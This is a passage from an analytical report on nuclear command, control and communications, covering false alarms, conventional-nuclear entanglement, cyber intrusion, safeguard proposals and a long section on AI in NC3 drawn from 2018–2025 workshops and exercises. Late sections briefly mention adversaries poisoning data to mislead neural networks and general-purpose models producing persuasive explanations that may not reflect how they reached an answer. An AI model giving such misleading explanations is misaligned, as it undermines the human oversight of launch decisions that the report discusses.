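Operators can reduce false alarms by accepting slower warning or more missed attacks, but they can't eliminate them. A 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which Nautilus obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, states that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, points out that the instruction sets two standards. Commanders facing short-range missiles accept more false reports in return for faster warning, since their forces have little time to react. For warning of an attack on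 North America, the instruction allows "little room for error". Strategic Command may have since replaced the instruction, but the trade-off does not depend on what equipment it uses.

### How a conventional war could reach nuclear command

In a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side might attack the other's command, communication and intelligence systems to gain an advantage on the battlefield. Some of these systems, including satellites, radars and communication links, also serve nuclear forces, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. In *For Better or For Worse*, James Acton (2019) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that entanglement creates a serious risk of inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act unintentionally brings the two sides closer to nuclear war.

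The workshop discussed a case in which Russia fires short-range conventional missiles, its opponents shoot them down, and Russia then attacks American satellites. If the satellites were helping the missile defences, Russian commanders could reasonably see the attack as an ordinary act of war. But if the same satellites also watched for nuclear attack, American commanders might reasonably think that Russia was blinding them before a nuclear strike.

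A state can also mistake another's conventional weapons for nuclear ones before anyone has fired them. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2020) notes that the debate has neglected this danger and concentrated on missiles in flight.

Acton expected the risk to depend on political relations, advances in non-nuclear weapons, military doctrine and what states do to reduce it. He thought the most promising steps were those a state can take alone, and the simplest is to make its military planners aware of the problem. Fully separating nuclear and conventional systems would go further. Israel insists on this, according to Avner Cohen's essay in the series, but Hayes and colleagues thought it unlikely elsewhere because states have good defence reasons for combining the two.

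Daryl Press of Dartmouth College was more pessimistic. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press (2019) argued that accurate weapons and better sensors have made command systems harder to protect, and that the way the United States fights puts them at risk from the start of a war. Almost every major US operation since 1991 has opened with strikes on the enemy's radars, military communications and leadership. Even attackers who want to spare nuclear command may misidentify a site or fail to foresee the wider effects of hitting it.

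Press also pointed out that some states need far more from NC3 than others. A state that wants only to retaliate has to get one simple order to whatever forces survive. Pakistan, North Korea and Russia rely on nuclear weapons to offset stronger conventional forces, so they may want to use a few during a war to make the enemy stop fighting. To do that, they would have to follow the battle, know which of their own forces remain, order a limited strike, judge its effect and then negotiate. Even mild damage to NC3 could put such a plan in doubt, so these states might feel threatened much earlier in a war than a state that plans only to retaliate.

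The steps such a state takes to protect itself could make matters worse. A higher alert level allows a faster response but increases the risk that a false alarm will start a war. Scattering weapons makes them harder to destroy, but the enemy could still disable them by killing the leaders. Letting officers in the field launch them would prevent this but bring back the risk of unauthorised use. Even switching on emergency communications meant to survive an attack may provoke one, because it may look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

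Press concluded that "it would be surprising" if a major conventional war in Korea did not go nuclear. He considered the danger less serious in the Baltic, though still very worrying, and thought it deserved serious study in the case of a war between the United States and China. His account of the pressures is persuasive, but his forecast for Korea also assumes that leaders who are losing touch with their forces will escalate. Some might instead decide to stop the war while they still could.

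Hayes and colleagues suggested that great powers could forgo attacks on conventional command systems at the start of a war. The United States would lose a major advantage by doing so, because such attacks have contributed a great deal to its one-sided victories. In *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Jones (2019) considered deliberate action against nuclear command. She acknowledged that it might limit the damage from an imminent strike, but warned that it could also provoke escalation. She noted that NC3 helps to keep nuclear weapons safe and secure even during a nuclear conflict, so damaging it may weaken the controls that the attacker most needs the enemy to keep.

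### Why secret cyber operations upset deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly what the other can do. A state can display its missiles without making them less dangerous, but it usually has to keep a cyber capability secret, because a target that learns of it can fix the weakness it exploits. Jon Lindsay's paper in the series, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), examines the incentives to penetrate NC3 and the miscalculations that may follow.

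A state that has secretly found a way to interfere with another's nuclear orders may take greater risks in a crisis, because it no longer fully believes the other's threats. The other state, unaware of the intrusion, stands firm because it trusts its weapons. The intruder can't correct this misunderstanding without giving up its advantage. It may also be wrong about how well its method will work, since it can hardly run a full test beforehand.

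If the target discovers the intrusion, it may not know who is responsible. Bracken thought governments overestimate their intelligence services' ability to identify an attacker, and he suggested that a third state might try to set two others against each other. Workshop participants also heard that secrecy within governments often prevents people who plan cyberattacks from seeing the work of those who defend against them, so a government may be slow to learn how vulnerable its own systems are.

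### Proposals to slow decisions and share safeguards

Hayes and colleagues expected that a thorough rethink of what NC3 is for would greatly reduce the role of launch under attack, except during a sustained crisis. They did not consider a surprise attack in calm times realistic. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, takes the opposite view and calls for better warning and for operators who train for actual surprise, so that the United States can deter a surprise first strike. *When the world's at stake*, in the same magazine, objects that the US government's Nuclear Posture Review assumed this threat and never weighed it against the danger that training for a prompt launch will lead to a mistaken one. The second argument is stronger, because a policy that reduces one risk by increasing another should be justified by comparing the two. But a single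 false alarm is most convincing during a crisis, which makes the conveners' exception for crises awkward.

Participants also questioned whether one person should be able to order a nuclear strike. One suggestion was a countersigning system, perhaps a variant of the French arrangement, in which the president would hold only half the codes. Opponents replied that adding people would slow decisions in a crisis and might push them into "even less rational spheres". That objection carries some weight when missiles are already on their way, but much less when a leader is considering a first strike and does not have to decide within minutes. Participants worried more about an ill-informed or ill-advised leader than a mad one, and a second signature would offer little protection against bad information or advice if both signatories had heard the same faulty briefing.

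Checks at the top matter less once authority has moved down the chain of command. Vipin Narang argues in his essay for the series that every nuclear state gives up sole physical control of its weapons at some point, though states differ in when they do so. The synthesis describes a crisis in Korea in August 1976 over the trimming of a poplar tree in the demilitarised zone. President Gerald Ford gave the American field commander advance authority to attack North Korean barracks if anyone interfered with the work. The conveners thought this could have led to the use of tactical nuclear weapons.

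Another proposal was for the United States to share permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. Earlier attempts to share them with the Soviet Union and then Russia had failed. Pakistan had declined help for fear of revealing its weapon designs, while China had asked for help with its command system and was refused. It is also disputed whether the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons permits such assistance. The locks would reduce the danger of a rogue launch but would not stop a leader from giving a valid order in response to a false alarm.

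The conveners also proposed better hotlines, regular contact between nuclear commanders and a multilateral code of conduct for NC3. They modeled the code on a 2002 agreement on missile proliferation, to which 138 states had subscribed. The code would spread common standards and good practice, but states would have to trust one another enough to discuss systems they keep secret, and compliance would be hard to verify. One participant, thinking of Russian violations of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, said that a treaty only one party observes is a losing one.

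A state can review its own safeguards without waiting for others. Congress later required, and President Biden ordered, an independent "fail-safe" review of American nuclear systems to help prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has published a call for other nuclear-armed states to do the same. Publishing some of the results would be harder, but the United States set a precedent when it released the 2011 warning instruction to Nautilus in redacted form. Hayes regards sharing such procedures among nuclear-armed states as the minimum starting point for meeting their legal duty to do everything possible to avoid a nuclear war.

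## Artificial intelligence in the workshops and in later exercises

Tech4GS and the Livermore centre held AI workshops in June and September 2018 that led to a joint paper in February 2019, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Military: Forever Altering Strategic Stability*. Zachary Davis (2019) drew on it for his October article, *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*. Davis worked at the Livermore centre and repeated some of the paper almost word for word, so the two are effectively one analysis.

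The discussions were more cautious than the subtitle. According to Technology for Global Security, the June participants agreed that AI was not "ready for primetime" in war because a system trained for one task could fail badly if the task changed even slightly. In September, some participants thought an AI arms race had already begun, while others thought people were exaggerating the consequences for international security. In *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*, Loss (2018) set the September discussion's time horizon at "the end of the next decade", or about 2030.

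### How better targeting could lead to early launch

The September participants saw the main danger as AI helping one state find another's nuclear forces. Satellites, drones and other sensors collect far more material than analysts can examine. Software can search it for objects of interest, as the Pentagon's Project Maven did when it used computer vision to help locate Islamic State fighters. If other software combines the results from many sensors quickly enough, commanders could track a mobile missile launcher and strike it before it moves.

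Gasser and colleagues report that participants thought a technologically advanced state might be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces with accurate conventional weapons, and that missile defences, also improved by AI, might stop whatever the rival fired back. Participants thought the rival would then have good reason to put its forces on alert, ready to launch on warning, which would leave it exposed to false alarms.

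To see how well the attacker's systems would have to work, suppose the rival has 100 mobile missiles with one warhead each, and each missile survives or is destroyed independently of the others.

| Missiles destroyed before launch | Remaining missiles intercepted | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 5 | 99% |
| 95% | 80% | 1 | 63% |
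| 99% | 90% | 0.1 | 10% |

Even in the last row, the attacker runs a one-in-ten risk of a nuclear explosion on its territory. The real risk is harder to estimate because the missiles would not survive or be destroyed independently of one another. A decoy that fools the software once may fool it every time, so many launchers could survive together. Davis similarly argued, without giving figures, that slightly better odds of destroying all but a few of an enemy's weapons still leave catastrophic risks.

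Those odds should deter the attacker, but they would not reassure the rival, which does not know how good the attacker's software is and could lose almost its whole force. Participants in the September workshop thought a successful disarming strike was not yet possible, but warned that the belief alone that an adversary was considering one could be destabilising. The Chinese generals in the Taiwan story from the October 2018 workshop act on such a belief. Participants also cited President Putin's boasts about weapons that could evade missile defences, which they saw as an attempt to preserve Russia's ability to retaliate.

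Fear does not have to lead to early launch. A threatened state could also hide its launchers better, build more of them or harden its bases. These measures cost money and may feed an arms race, but they do not shorten the time for a decision. Davis expected such countermeasures and concluded that the basic logic of deterrence "remains steady", partly because China and Russia would eventually have similar systems. This conclusion is reasonable over the long run, but the danger is greatest before the countermeasures are ready, when a state that feels exposed can raise its alert level within hours.

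### Speed and bad data

AI could also hasten escalation without threatening anyone's nuclear forces. Davis recalled that on October 19, 1962, three days into the Cuban Missile Crisis, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except immediate military action. Diplomacy ended the crisis less than two weeks later. Battlefield software that finds targets and recommends strikes faster would strengthen the case for immediate action because, as Davis noted, its designers had not designed it to account for news of negotiations.

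An opponent can alter data so subtly that neither a person nor a neural network notices, and users who cannot see how the software reaches its conclusions may not realise that anything is wrong. If the software then picks the wrong target, the mistake could widen the war. Participants compared this with the mistaken American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which did not involve AI.

Some participants worried that AI would work too well, and others that it would not work. These fears are compatible, because a system that often misidentifies launchers could still frighten the state whose launchers it is looking for and give its owner unjustified confidence.

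### Possible benefits

The same techniques could make a crisis less dangerous. Participants in the September workshop thought AI might help early warning radars separate signals from noise, track objects in space and detect intruders in command networks. Davis added that better intelligence would improve strategic stability to the extent that it led to better-informed decisions. He described a Livermore project in which neural networks searched images, text and video for signs that a country was developing nuclear weapons.

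Simulation is a less certain benefit. In a March 2019 version of *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, Davis (2019) counted AI-assisted wargames among the uses unlikely to undermine stability. By October he had added an exception for games whose results badly influenced decisions. The exception is significant because wargames are meant to inform decisions.

AI was a small part of the January 2019 workshop on NC3, one of several new technologies discussed along with quantum computing, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles. Hayes and colleagues report that participants saw possible gains in data processing and early warning. Participants also heard that machine learning was mostly untested "in the wild", and they heard repeated warnings about hype. The conveners concluded that nuclear commanders could not fully understand how even their existing systems worked.

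### Automation in China and Russia

Participants expected China to adopt AI in NC3 sooner than the United States, which has to replace or connect decades-old equipment. China was adding modern technology to a much simpler system, and participants worried that it might not clearly understand the weaknesses it was introducing.

Two essays in the series developed this point. In one, Fiona Cunningham suggested that the Chinese military might be more open to some emerging technologies because they could compensate for its shortcomings. She described "automated command and control", a closed network that gives missile brigades rapid communications. In the other, Elsa Kania wrote that the military was using AI to support the targeting and guidance of conventional missiles, some of which might also carry nuclear warheads. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a later IST study by Wehsener,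 Reddie and colleagues (2023), repeats these findings. Neither essay shows that China had automated a launch decision, and the workshop left open whether Chinese planners wanted to.

Russia already relied heavily on automation. Participants heard in January 2019 that algorithms interpret the data from its early warning sensors, while a person monitors the algorithms and rarely needs to intervene. They also heard that the system could fail because of staff errors, natural phenomena the algorithms did not cover, or ignorance of other countries' missiles. A person who rarely intervenes gets little practice at correcting the algorithms, but would have to correct them in a situation their designers had not foreseen.

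Leonid Ryabikhin's essay on Russia covers how orders go out. Wehsener and colleagues cite him on an automated command system and on Perimetr, a secretive retaliation system. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each hold a nuclear briefcase, and two of the three briefcases can activate the command system. Perimetr is allegedly still active and probably uses software to combine sensor readings and detect a nuclear strike. It might be able to make decisions fully automatically, but people generally take part in its operation.

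### The "dead hand" dispute

Perimetr is nicknamed the "dead hand" because it is meant to ensure retaliation even if Russia's leaders are dead. In August 2019 Curtis McGiffin, who had contributed a paper on future NC3 to the January workshop, and Adam Lowther argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own dead hand. They feared that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. They wrote that an AI-based system could detect an attack and direct a response decided in advance.

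They had identified a real problem, since the October 2018 workshop's timings left a president no time to spare when missiles were launched from close by. But a system that acts on warning would also act on false warnings. On the figures in the previous section's calm-day example, if a machine fired whenever two independent sensors agreed, about 99 in 100 of its launches would be mistakes. Its designers could require stronger evidence in calm periods, but they would have to decide in advance how likely an attack was in each kind of crisis.

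Analysts usually describe Perimetr as acting only after it detects signs of nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leadership. Such a system is less likely to start a war by mistake than one that acts on warning of an attack. It might also reduce the pressure on a president to fire early, since retaliation would no longer depend on the president's survival. Britain pursues the same end without a machine. Each prime minister writes a secret letter to the commander of each missile submarine, who opens it only after a series of checks.

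Philip Reiner of Tech4GS and Alexa Wehsener responded to the idea of automation that November in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, also published in War on the Rocks. They saw AI's value in processing and presenting information for people. The 2023 study, which they wrote with two colleagues, took the same view of American practice. Using AI this way avoids the worst risk of a dead hand, but a leader who receives bad information can still make a disastrous choice.

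The September 2018 participants had thought it highly unlikely that any leader would "knowingly" delegate a launch decision to a machine. But in June, participants had warned that attacks might become too fast or complicated for people to choose a response in time. Officers could then end up only approving what the software recommended, without anyone having knowingly delegated the decision.

### The 2023 exercise

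By 2023, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had shifted its attention from the use of AI to find missiles to its use in advising leaders. *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI* (2024) describes the institute's 2023 study as building on the January 2019 workshop. The State Department's arms control bureau paid for the study. The researchers held discussions and workshops in the San Francisco area and Washington, then ran a tabletop exercise with officials and AI researchers, including specialists in AI safety.

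Players advised the leader of a country in a crisis involving four fictional states. In the first round they considered adding AI to their nuclear systems, and then an adversary tried to match and outdo them. Later rounds combined separate data streams, fed them into software that advised leaders, and introduced attacks on that software. In the last round the software also helped choose targets.

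The players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines. Some explained that leaders learn how much to doubt human intelligence reports but have no comparable experience with algorithms. Others replied that people probably overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. The researchers did not measure this difference in trust and called for further study. The players were judging software that existed only in a scenario. An officer who had used a similar tool every day for a year might trust it far more, perhaps too much, a danger that some players raised.

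Most players had little objection to CasX, an imaginary tool meant to reduce casualties, but DialY, another imaginary tool that assessed the risk of escalation, was much more controversial. Some thought DialY might suit conventional operations better, or be useful if it suggested ways to reduce the risk. Casualty estimates can also be badly wrong, but a mistaken judgement that the enemy is about to escalate could prompt a first strike.

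Many players wanted to keep the systems switched on during the crisis to see how well they performed, and some were willing to test them but not to use them. That distinction would be hard to maintain, because an adviser who has seen a prediction of attack cannot easily ignore it. A technical participant suggested a more practical rule, that people should treat the software's output as a hypothesis to check and never as confirmation of one they already held.

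The exercise also exposed a misunderstanding about the word "explainable". AI researchers used it to refer to technical methods for examining how a model reaches its results, while policymakers often meant that an expert could describe the reasoning to them. An official told that a system was explainable could therefore expect an explanation that nobody could give.

Like the September 2018 participants, Wehsener and colleagues thought a full arms control treaty on AI faced considerable obstacles, because they expected verification to be nearly impossible for software with so many civilian uses. The study proposed four kinds of confidence-building measures: promises to renounce or limit AI in certain weapons, common standards, training for officials, and better crisis communications. Players disagreed about how much to share. Helping an adversary test its software could prevent an accidental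 war but could also reveal enough to improve the adversary's weapons. Eric Grosse's proposal to help rivals build simpler command systems raises the same difficulty.

### The 2025 exercise

On April 10, 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) brought more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and people from civil society to Washington for another exercise, which looked five years ahead. IST's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes four imaginary worlds, "AI Stability Zone", "AI Arms Race", "Human Controlled Stability" and "Asymmetric Instability", which differed in how far states had added AI to NC3, how they governed it and how much people oversaw it. In each world, groups considered strategic warning, decision support and "adaptive targeting".

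The exercise allowed for more outcomes than the 2018 discussions had. Two of its four worlds were nominally stable, so participants could ask which rules and safeguards might make AI in NC3 tolerable. The description gives the worlds and questions but not the participants' answers, so the exercise is evidence of how IST's thinking had developed, but not of which world is most likely.

### Assumptions that have dated

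In 2018 and 2019 the participants mostly understood military AI as narrow pattern recognition. Davis wrote that AI was very good at finding needles in haystacks "as long as you know what you are looking for", and that human-like reasoning was a long way off. The June 2018 participants thought that a system needed huge numbers of human-labelled examples and could not learn ideas that nobody could express in numbers, and that it would take many systems to do the varied work of one person.

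Those assumptions no longer hold. General-purpose models learn from ordinary text, discuss strategy, write software and carry out long tasks as agents. In a crisis, one model could summarise the intelligence, draft a president's options and argue for one. Even the 2023 exercise did not really cover this possibility, because it used separate algorithms for separate jobs. The June participants' advice has held up better than their forecast, because they urged governments to plan for truly powerful AI before it arrived.

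Several of their concerns remain. Opponents can still corrupt data, and there is still no collection of real nuclear attacks on which to train or test a warning system. Some players in 2023 objected that a machine could not explain its conclusions. Current models readily produce fluent explanations, but these may not describe how the model reached its answer, and a persuasive explanation could make a tired adviser less likely to question that answer. Davis expected AI-supported surveillance systems to affect stability in Asia and Europe within five to ten years, between 2024 and 2029, and it is not yet clear whether he was right.

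### Commitments to human control

Horowitz (2026) cites two commitments by governments to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second commitment was a step forward for China, which, according to Wehsener and colleagues, had until then largely avoided discussing the risks that emerging technology poses to nuclear deterrence. Russia was not a party to either commitment.

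Both are political statements with no means of verification. The 2022 text covers the information leaders receive as well as the order they give, while the 2024 agreement covers only the decision. A president who had four minutes to approve the single option a model recommended would satisfy the 2024 agreement, because the president would still be making the decision. Whether the 2022 commitment would rule this out depends on how much human involvement it was meant to require in preparing the recommendation.
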